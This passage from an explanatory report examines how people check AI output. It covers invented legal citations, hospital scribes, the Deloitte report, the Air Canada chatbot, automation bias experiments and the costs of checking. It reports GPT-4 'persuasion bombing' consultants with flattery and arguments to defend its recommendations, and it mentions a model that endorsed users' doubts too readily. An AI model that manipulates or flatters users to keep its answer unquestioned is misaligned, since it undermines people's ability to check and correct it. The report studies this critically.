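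Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps a public database of such cases. He includes a decision if it discusses the use of AI more than in passing and the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. An opponent's allegation is usually not enough. The database had 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

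Most of these cases don't involve lawyers being punished. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026. In 885, the person using AI had no lawyer, and 587 involved a lawyer. Of those 587, 116 had a professional sanction on record, and 158 had a financial penalty or an order to pay costs, with a median of $3,000.

Vaquill also found that only 117 of the lawyers' entries named the AI tool. Most of these named general chatbots such as ChatGPT, but roughly 30 to 40 named products sold to lawyers. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which specialist legal research tools gave false answers 17–33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. A law firm that banned ChatGPT but allowed a specialist product would therefore still have to check citations.

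Charlotin's database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because it includes only errors that somebody caught and a court wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings used AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. But a detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Charlotin logged 376 cases in the third quarter of 2026, which would be one in 100 AI-assisted filings if there were 37,600 that quarter, or one in 10,000 if there were 3.76 million.

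The count has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports 117 for the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and told her, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". If more people are using AI to write filings, the rate may have fallen faster than the count. But recent quarters may be incomplete because Charlotin is still finding decisions. Courts may also be catching fewer errors as the errors become subtler, since a real case that doesn't support the argument is much harder to spot than one that doesn't exist.

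British counts depend just as much on who compiles them. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October. The Guardian found at least 25 from 2026 alone in England and Wales, according to GSMinfo's Ukrainian news report *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами*. The authorities publish no count.

Lawyers are supposed to stand behind the filings they sign, but they don't always read them. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a New York case in which a lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers he had not written or reviewed. One of these papers still contained a chatbot's introduction to "a revised and more coherent version of the text". In June 2026 the court ordered sanctions over later filings in the case, nearly all of which showed signs of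 AI fabrication.

Judges have made similar mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal court order that cited a decision that didn't exist, misquoted a law and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used AI to help draft it. The court called the errors "clerical", but in October 2026 an appeals court threw out a later order in the dispute and gave the case to another judge.

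### Medicine

Hospitals can check some AI against their own patients' records, which researchers call local evaluation. If a model predicts which patients will become seriously ill overnight, a hospital can run it on last year's patients and see how many of its predictions came true. It can also check for bias, such as whether the model misses more cases in one ethnic group than another.

In a 2025 article in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues found from a 2023 survey that 65% of American hospitals used AI or predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy with their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. These are about 40% and 29% of all hospitals, respectively. Hospitals were more likely to evaluate their models if they had high profit margins, belonged to a larger health system or had built models themselves.

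Of the hospitals that used models, 79% got some from the supplier of their electronic records, and they could not assume that the supplier had tested the models on patients like theirs. A small rural hospital might therefore have the most need to check the models itself, but be least able to afford it.

The study mostly concerned predictive models rather than language models, and the two are checked differently. A prediction about tonight can be checked against what happened by the morning. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and uses a language model to draft the doctor's note. The patient's existing record can show that the note has the wrong dose of a long-standing medicine, but checking what the patient said about a new chest pain requires a recording or somebody's memory of the conversation.

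Hospitals may not have the recording. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that Nabla, which sells a scribe, erased the original audio for data safety reasons. Deleting the audio protects patients' privacy, but the doctor must then check the draft from memory, perhaps after several more appointments. If the note leaves out a symptom that the doctor has also forgotten, nobody else at the hospital can recover it.

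A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 2025, randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes, one of them Nabla's, or to their usual way of writing notes. Doctors who used the scribes reported occasional inaccuracies that mattered clinically, and there was one mild safety incident. Because the trial relied on doctors to report inaccuracies, it doesn't show how many they missed.

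Rosalia Tungaraza of Baptist Health pointed out that doctors' careers are at stake. But doctors also have little time, and they bought or accepted the scribe to spend less of it on notes.

### Government and consulting

Governments often publish the reports they commission, so anyone can look up the references. The most prominent failure of this kind involved the consultancy Deloitte Australia.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, including a book it attributed to a law professor at his university. The Australian Financial Review reported the errors in August.

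In early October the department replaced the report with a corrected version. Deloitte had removed false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. It also disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which ran on the department's own computing account. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations based on a flawed and originally undisclosed method.

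Deloitte and the department each had months to look up the references, but an outsider found the errors by reading the report. Rudge had the advantage of knowing the professor's field, and he thought the book's title was odd for her. But anyone with a library catalogue could have discovered that the book didn't exist.

Contracts can require disclosure before publication. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers departments model clauses that require suppliers to disclose their use of AI and get approval for it. With a clause like this, the department would have known to check the report more carefully, but somebody would still have had to look up each reference.

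KPMG has had the same problem as Deloitte. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) describes the discovery of invented material in a KPMG publication. The article cites GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text and so benefits from such discoveries. KPMG also sponsored the Melbourne survey about workers who don't evaluate AI's output.

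Some official documents can't be checked against a public source. According to GSMinfo, a British police officer investigating threats against a woman gave transcripts of conversations with her to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it for a hard-hitting, emotional statement, in her name, that would move the judge. A court can't look up how a victim felt, so only the woman herself could have said whether the statement was true.

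### Answers that go straight to customers

When a chatbot answers customers directly, no employee reads the answer first. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*).

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. He bought the ticket, travelled and applied. Air Canada refused, because its policy did not allow claims after the journey. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page that explained the policy.

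Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal compared this to claiming that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

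The conversation took place the month ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot was probably not a large language model. But the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology, so a company with a newer chatbot could face the same claim. Air Canada could have found the error by comparing the chatbot's answers with its own policy page. Moffatt, who had kept a screenshot, learned of it only when the airline refused him a refund.

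### Ease of checking, liability and regulation

Checking could differ between these fields because of how easy the outputs are to check, what the person responsible stands to lose, or what the rules require.

The answers to Stack Overflow's survey suggest that ease of checking best explains which outputs people trust. It also explains which errors become public. Anyone can look up a cited case or book and find that it doesn't exist, but hardly anyone would know that a doctor's note left out a symptom.

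The public cases are therefore a poor guide to which field checks best. Law may look worse than medicine mainly because opponents and judges look up citations and publish what they find, whereas an error in a patient's note may stay there for years.

But some lawyers skip even an easy check. Looking up a citation takes minutes, and a lawyer who files an invented one risks a fine, public embarrassment and perhaps suspension. Even so, the number of American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to Vaquill. The use of AI also grew, so the penalties may have prevented many more cases.

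One reason may be that courts often base the penalty partly on what a lawyer does after somebody finds the error. Vaquill describes a February 2026 case in which an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Such penalties give lawyers a stronger reason to admit errors than to check for them before filing.

People who represent themselves account for about 59% of the American entries. Their larger share could be because, unlike lawyers, they have no licence to lose, but they also know less law and often can't afford the main databases. They may also make more AI-assisted filings, though nobody knows how many each group makes. Comparing the two groups therefore doesn't isolate the effect of liability.

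The evidence for regulation is weaker, partly because many of the rules came after the failures. UNC Law Library reports that the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. If invented citations then became less common in Florida relative to similar states, that would be some evidence that such a rule works. Lawyers already had a duty not to cite invented cases, so the new rule mostly makes them confirm that they have checked.

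How easy outputs are to check therefore seems to explain the differences between fields better than liability or regulation does. Liability probably matters more within a field, once a check is easy enough to do. Hospitals fit this too, since those with more money and their own model builders were more likely to evaluate their models. Deployers can also make some outputs easier to check. A hospital could keep an AI scribe's audio until the doctor has signed the note, and an insurer could make its model quote the policy clause behind every refusal, so that a claims handler can find it in seconds.

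## Do human checks catch errors, and when are they worth the cost?

Reviewers catch fewer errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion with less scrutiny than it needs. For example, a claims handler who can find the policy clause in seconds may still skim it, assume that it fits the letter and click "approve".

### Why people overlook a machine's mistakes

Psychologists studied automation bias long before language models existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on aviation, medicine and military work. The review distinguished complacency, or relying on automated advice, from bias, or acting on the advice without verifying it independently. It attributed both to how people divide their attention. A pilot with many instruments to watch will look less often at one that has never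 been wrong, which is usually sensible.

People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find particular objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a letter is a different task, but a handler who has approved 50 good letters in a row has a similar reason to expect the next one to be good. Improving the model could therefore lower the share of errors that handlers catch, and the firm would gain less from the improvement than it expected.

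Reviewers lose a useful warning sign when a model writes fluently. A muddled sentence in a colleague's letter might prompt a manager to check the figures, but a model's letter usually reads just as well when the deadline is wrong.

Tired or hurried people check less. Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which describes a medical trial, lists long shifts and payments that reward speed over thoroughness among the pressures on doctors. An insurer that sets its handlers a target of 100 letters a day also puts pressure on them to hurry.

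Finally, the person may have nothing to compare the output with. A handler who has only the model's summary of a 60-page claim file can notice that the summary contradicts itself, but not that it leaves out the customer's second policy.

### What reviewers catch in experiments

Researchers usually measure detection rates by giving people outputs with known errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises one such study, published by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The researchers gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether their edits removed the errors.

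On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

This is the medical experiment most similar to the insurer's claim letters, because a professional reads a draft and decides whether to send it. The physicians caught about one third of the errors, well below the 80% that the invented insurer's careful readers caught. But there were only four errors, so the result depends heavily on how hard they were to spot. The physicians were also answering simulated messages, and might have taken more care with a patient they knew, or less at the end of a busy day.

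Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In mid-2025 they diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six cases.

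The physicians who got sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who got the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six patients. If the two groups did equally well on the three patients with sound advice, the gap on the other three must have been about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

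The trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, even for trained physicians. It had no group that worked without AI, so it does not show that an assistant that is sometimes wrong is worse than no assistant.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' answers before and after they saw a model's answer. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

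Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The average hides a large difference between the questions CORA got right and those it got wrong, which can be calculated from the published counts:

| | CORA right (644 answers) | CORA wrong (92 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physicians right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians ended with the right answer about a third of the time, close to the detection rate in the study of patient messages. They would have done better on those questions without CORA.

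The table also shows that a human check can make the output less accurate. Physicians using their own judgement were right 608 times (577 + 31), but would have been right 644 times if they had accepted every one of CORA's answers. They corrected 31 of CORA's wrong answers but ended with a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right.

A hospital shouldn't conclude that its doctors should accept every answer, because the questions came from public tests, which the model could have seen in training. When Chanda and colleagues gave CORA open-ended questions based on newer case reports, the version built on a similar model, Llama 4, got 62% right. The two kinds of question are not directly comparable, but a doctor who accepted every answer in ordinary practice would probably do much worse than 644 out of 736.

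A randomised medical trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), also found that physicians with AI had no automatic advantage over the AI alone, though they did better than physicians with conventional resources. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 improved physicians' scores on decisions about patient care but slowed them down.

People sometimes resist wrong advice much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested a program that reads images of lung tissue. The program's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of those 120 (10%) met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The pathologists had an independent source, because they could examine the tissue themselves. The program also gave a prediction rather than persuasive prose. A claims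 handler is in a similar position with the policy open, but not with only the model's summary.

### Questioning the model

A worried user might ask the model to justify its answer, but the same model produces the justification, so it is not an independent check.

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 employees of the consultancy BCG who tried to validate GPT-4's work. They had to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

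When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually produced more statistics and arguments for it. If they pushed harder, the replies also included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further questions, GPT-4 used a wider mix of claims about credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

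*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants at 244. The 72 were probably those in that group who tried to validate the output. Neither account says how many consultants doubted a wrong answer and then accepted it, which is what a deployer would most want to know. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may respond differently when challenged.

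Questioning a model would not necessarily be a more useful check if the model gave way more readily. OpenAI's 2025 problem with flattery was that a model endorsed users' doubts too readily. A model that abandons a correct deadline because the handler seems doubtful is no more reliable than one that defends a wrong deadline. In both cases, the reply depends partly on the conversation and not only on what the policy says.

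The people in the study checked a model by talking to it. A handler who compares the letter with the policy record doesn't have to argue with the model, and the researchers themselves recommend checking facts outside the chat. One of them, Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick, therefore went too far in telling Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised."

People also seem to put less effort into checking when they trust the model. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI at work. Workers reported thinking less critically about a task when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do it, and more critically when they were more confident in their own ability.

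These findings are all self-reported. The researchers did not observe the work or count the errors, and people may not notice how hard they are thinking. It is also unclear whether trusting the AI makes people think less. Someone who uses AI to shorten an email may trust it and think little because the task is easy, and then the trust does no harm. Still, the result fits the experiments, and a manager who wants careful reviewers would be unwise to tell them how good the model is.

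### Remedies

Citing a source for each claim saves the reader from searching for one, but the trial of CORA shows that it can backfire as well as help. When physicians started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, they switched to the right answer in 77% of cases where they judged that a source supported CORA, and in 34% where they judged that none did.

But when CORA was wrong, the same signal misled physicians who had started with the right answer. They kept that answer in only 8 of 23 cases when CORA's answer appeared to have support, compared with 23 of 25 when it did not. A real source can seem to support a wrong answer if, for instance, it describes the right disease but a different group of patients.

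Those groups are small, and nobody randomly assigned the physicians to see supportive sources. Questions with convincing but wrong support may have been harder. Even so, an insurer that makes its model quote a policy clause should also show the handler the policy's date and the exceptions that follow the clause, because the quotation alone may make a wrong refusal look more convincing.

Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of the advice did not remove the harm.

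Another approach is to highlight the parts of an output that are most likely to be wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 programmers. Highlighting code to which the model had given a low probability was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting code that a separate model predicted a programmer would edit helped participants finish faster and make more targeted changes.

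The difference makes sense because a model may give a low probability to an unusual but correct variable name and a high probability to a common mistake. The insurer's software could highlight the excess, the deadline and the decision on cover in every letter, because errors there do the most damage, but handlers may then stop reading the rest.

People could also decide on an answer before they see the model's. This gives them something to compare it with, and makes it harder to mistake the model's reasoning for their own. The evidence that this helps is mixed, and none of the following studies shows that it makes people better at catching the model's mistakes. All the physicians in the CORA trial answered first, and many still gave up a right answer, but the trial had no group that saw CORA's answer straight away. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis both as a first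 and as a second opinion. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after they used a chatbot, and their accuracy rose.

Answering first also takes time, and a handler who writes a whole letter before seeing the model's draft has no use for the draft. It makes more sense to ask the handler first for one or two important facts, such as the excess and whether the policy covers the loss, as long as they come from the policy and not from the model's summary.

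A firm can plant test errors to find out whether any of these measures work. Airport security systems sometimes insert an image of a weapon into an X-ray of a harmless bag, to test the operator and keep them alert. An insurer could do the same by putting 100 faulty letters into its handlers' queue each month and blocking them from being sent. If handlers caught 60, their true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. Handlers would also see errors more often.

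The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Between them, the systems caught all but seven, and those seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People might find omissions hard too, since there is no wrong sentence to notice. An insurer that plants only wrong figures could get a reassuring detection rate while its handlers overlook letters that don't mention the right to appeal.

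### How many errors remain

Since a check catches errors × coverage × detection rate, the number left after it is

remaining errors = errors × (1 − coverage × detection rate)

Take the invented insurer again, with 300 material errors in 10,000 letters a month. If its staff check half of the letters, chosen at random, and find 60% of the errors in them,

300 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 210

errors remain. If they check all the letters and still find 60%, 120 remain. If they check all the letters but do only as well as the physicians who answered patients' messages, about 200 remain, so reading everything at that rate is hardly better than reading half of the letters properly.

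When checking hours are fixed, staff who check more letters have less time for each and tend to catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose the insurer's staff have 333 hours a month for checking, which allows four minutes for each of 5,000 letters or two minutes for each of 10,000. If they catch 60% of the errors when they spend four minutes on a letter, reading all 10,000 for two minutes each is better only if they catch more than 30%. A firm that has never measured its detection rates can't make this choice sensibly, and if it requires someone to approve every letter, it has chosen to check them all without knowing whether that catches more errors.

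*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a customer-support software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed within a year. The study analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then, the number of proposed changes had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

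The share of changes that got a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. A silent approval doesn't prove that the review was careless, because a good change may need no comment. But reviewers whose number of changes doubled left comments in about as many reviews as before, and most of their additional reviews were silent approvals.

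The number of changes that got no human review grew faster than the percentage did, because the engineers were also proposing more changes. For every 100 changes they proposed in early 2025, about 11 got no human review. By the end of the study, they were proposing 310 changes for every 100 before, and about 99 of those got none. People were also doing more careful reviewing, and the number of changes with written comments rose from about 39 to 65, but the amount of code grew much faster.

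Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, people may never have caught very much, or the new code may have been easier to get right. Any damage may also not have appeared yet. Because these measures miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, He and colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

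The company was also keen on AI and set no limit on AI spending, so most firms probably wouldn't increase their output this much. The problem should still be common wherever AI reduces the work of writing but not of reviewing.

The pattern is less uniform in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that visibly used AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few people who submit many changes may account for it. Among contributors the researchers call "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

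*On Autopilot?* (2026) found less checking in its sample of open-source projects, where most changes made by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. People with no ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. This is surprising, because an outsider is less likely to know what a change might break. None of these studies measured how many faults the reviewers found.

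### What checking costs

Finance departments report spending a lot of time checking AI output. Datarails, which sells software to them, commissioned a survey in July 2026 of 270 chief financial officers and other finance leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees and $100 million in revenue. The Daily Upside's *CFOs Add AI Fact-Checking to Duty List* reports that 96% of these leaders spent at least a tenth of their working day verifying or correcting AI output. ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* reports that finance teams as a whole spent 26% of their week on it, and that 8% of the leaders spent more than half their time.

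In a 40-hour week, 26% is more than ten hours. The survey can't support the headline's claim that this time is wasted, because it doesn't include how many errors the teams found or what those errors would have cost. A team that stops one false figure from reaching investors may have used its ten hours well. The question also combined verifying with correcting, and a firm has to correct an error however it finds it.

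Datarails sells an alternative to general-purpose AI, so it benefits if finance leaders think that checking general-purpose AI is a burden. The leaders were also estimating their teams' time from memory. Among leaders whose data was spread across disconnected systems, 76% said their teams spent more than a quarter of their time on verification. That result is plausible despite Datarails' interest, because checking a figure takes longer when the right answer could be in any of several databases.

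Most of these leaders seem to consider the checks necessary. Only 5% would give an AI-produced financial report to their board without human review. Board reports are worth checking carefully because there are few of them and a mistake could be very expensive.

In medicine, checking can use up most of the time a draft saves. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply in research at New York University, and warns that reviewing and editing could offset long-term gains. A physician who spent an extra half-minute looking up each patient's medicines would lose the whole saving. C4TBH's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations found that drafts could sometimes add editing work.

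Trials in working hospitals also suggest that clinicians don't accept drafts uncritically. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in these trials used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. This is consistent with the study in which physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, because a physician can shorten a draft and make it friendlier but still leave a wrong dose in it.

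### When a check pays

The cost of a check is easier to judge when we compare it with the loss it prevents. Suppose a handler is about to check one letter. The letter contains a material error with a probability equal to the error rate, and the handler finds that error with a probability equal to the detection rate. Finding it avoids the loss that the error would have caused. On average, then, the check pays for itself when

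error rate × detection rate × loss per error > cost of the check

With an error rate of 3%, a detection rate of 60% and a cost of £2 per letter, the check pays if the average loss per error exceeds

£2 ÷ (0.03 × 0.6) ≈ £111

The monthly totals give the same answer. Checking all 10,000 letters costs £20,000 and catches 180 errors, or about £111 per error caught. The loss from an error should include everything that catching it would save, such as overpayments, compensation and staff time spent on complaints, minus the cost of correcting the letter before it goes out.

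The threshold changes a great deal with the letter and the quality of the check. Southern Mutual, the invented insurer that tested 500 letters, found an error rate of 1% for simple claims and 11% for complicated ones:

| Letters checked | Error rate | Detection rate | Cost per letter | Loss per error needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All letters | 3% | 60% | £2 | £111 |
| All letters, read less carefully | 3% | 33% | £2 | £202 |
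| Simple claims | 1% | 60% | £2 | £333 |
| Complicated claims | 11% | 60% | £2 | £30 |
| Complicated claims, slower check | 11% | 60% | £6 | £91 |

If a typical error costs £150, Southern should check the complicated letters, even at £6 each, and send the simple ones unchecked. Northern Mutual can't use the rule because it knows only that it saw no errors in 20 letters. Its error rate could be anything from zero to more than 10%, so the threshold could be anything from infinity to about £30.

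A firm can use the rule to decide whether to add a check to a model it already uses, but not whether to use the model at all. It could find that a £6 check is worthwhile but that each draft saves only £5, in which case its staff should write the letters themselves. Staff make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would also count the errors in the letters they write.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores the errors that a check can introduce. In the CORA trial, physicians ended with the wrong answer in about 10% of the cases where the assistant was right. If handlers also turn correct letters into wrong ones, the firm has to subtract that harm from the benefit of checking. Even a low rate of such mistakes matters when most letters are correct. At an error rate of 3%, a handler who catches 60% of the errors but introduces a material error into 2% of the correct letters will catch about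 180 errors in 10,000 letters and create about 194.

The estimated average loss can also be badly wrong if the worst errors are very rare. Suppose one letter in a million commits the insurer to paying £10 million that it doesn't owe. That adds £10 to the expected loss per letter. A check that caught 60% of such errors would prevent £6 of that loss, three times what the check costs. But an insurer that sends 120,000 letters a year would see such an error only about once in eight years. Its records would probably contain none, so the check would look like a waste of money.

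Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million error rate by reading letters, and a manager can justify almost any check by imagining a large enough disaster. It is usually better to prevent the disaster another way. For example, the insurer could set its software to hold any letter that promises more than £50,000 until a senior person approves it. This would cost very little because few letters promise that much.

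Some losses fall on people outside the organisation. If a letter wrongly refuses a £3,000 claim and the customer believes it, the customer loses £3,000 and the insurer saves it. An insurer that counted only its own money would treat this error as a gain and see no reason to look for it. The rule gives a defensible answer only if "loss" includes what customers, patients and others lose.

Checks also show the firm which kinds of claim the model gets wrong and whether an update has made it worse. The firm therefore has good reason to keep checking a random sample of letters after the stopping point set by the rule.

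Finally, the rule treats the detection rate as fixed, but handlers may get worse at finding errors. Handlers who used to write letters know where mistakes tend to occur, but those who have only ever approved a model's drafts may not. He and colleagues cite work on software which argues that long reliance on AI can erode the skills people need to evaluate code, though that work offers a conceptual framework and no measurements. If the insurer's detection rate slipped from 60% to 40% over a few years, the loss needed to justify a £2 check would rise from £111 to £167. The insurer might then drop the check because it no longer paid, even though reliance on the model had made the check less effective. Having handlers write a few letters a week from scratch would cost money and save none immediately, but it would help the firm keep people who can recognise a wrong letter.

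## How do deployers test and monitor models at scale?

An insurer that wants to know how its model behaves across 10,000 letters a month has to test it on a set of cases before release (evaluation) and keep measuring its outputs afterwards (monitoring), because a claims handler who checks one letter learns only whether that letter is right. Deployers usually collect test cases, set a pass mark, test the system, release it to a few users, sample its live outputs, log what it does, and test it again whenever the model changes.

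### Test cases and pass marks

An insurer that uses a model to write letters about claims can test it better on its own past claims than on a published benchmark, because past claims come with the insurer's policy documents and reflect the mix of claims the model will handle. The insurer might take 500 closed claims and ask two experienced handlers to agree on what a correct letter about each one must state, such as the excess, the deadline and whether the policy covers the loss.

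Many teams deploy agents without a set of test cases with expected outputs. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose agents already served real users, and 15 had no such set. Those 15 relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions of a system to different users and compare the results. Of the other five teams, one had experts write the answers from scratch, and four adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets. Teams lack test sets partly because building them is slow. Those in regulated fields found no public data to use and spent months collecting and labelling their own.

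Teams in several fields started with a small set of questions and agreed answers, then added cases from real use once an expert had reviewed them. An insurer, for example, can turn a complaint about a wrong deadline into a test case, and will then notice if a later version makes the same mistake. Engineers also need to keep some cases aside, because if they rewrite the model's instructions until it passes all 500 test claims, its score will overstate how well it does on new ones.

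The pass mark should depend on both how often an error occurs and how much harm it does. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who work on products built on language models. They distinguish deciding what to measure from deciding how good is good enough, and point out that the second involves a value judgement. An insurer might accept a clumsy tone in 5% of letters but wrong refusals in almost none. It also needs to know how often its own staff make the same mistakes. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, only 39% of respondents compared their agent with other software or with people doing the same work.

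A small test set makes it hard to choose a fair pass mark. Suppose the insurer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of letters contain a material error. With 300 test letters, it can allow only one error. A model with a true error rate of 1% would then fail about four times in five. With 1,000 letters, it can allow 12 errors, and the same model would pass about four times in five.

A failed test doesn't show the insurer what to fix. Some teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had plenty of results but couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the instructions, the search for documents or the model. The insurer could narrow this down by manually giving the model the correct policy. If the model then stops giving the wrong excesses, the search tool was probably finding the wrong policy.

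Many teams also use "vibe checks", in which somebody looks at a few outputs and forms an impression. Van der Maden and colleagues defend these as a necessary response to unpredictable models. A person reading freely can notice a kind of error that nobody thought to test for, but a vibe check can't show how common that error is.

### Sampling live outputs

A system that passes its test can still fail in use, so it makes sense to start with a few users. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they released agents to their own employees first, because errors there do less harm and experts are close by. The insurer could let the model draft one letter in twenty, or 500 a month, and have a handler read each one. An error that occurs in one letter in five has a 99% chance of appearing in the first 20 letters, but rarer errors take much more reading to find.

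Suppose the insurer later reads a random sample of 300 letters and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

so the insurer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of letters gives nearly the same limit for any large sample without errors. When the sample does contain errors, a similar calculation gives a range of plausible rates, which statisticians call a confidence interval:

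| Letters read | Errors found | Plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
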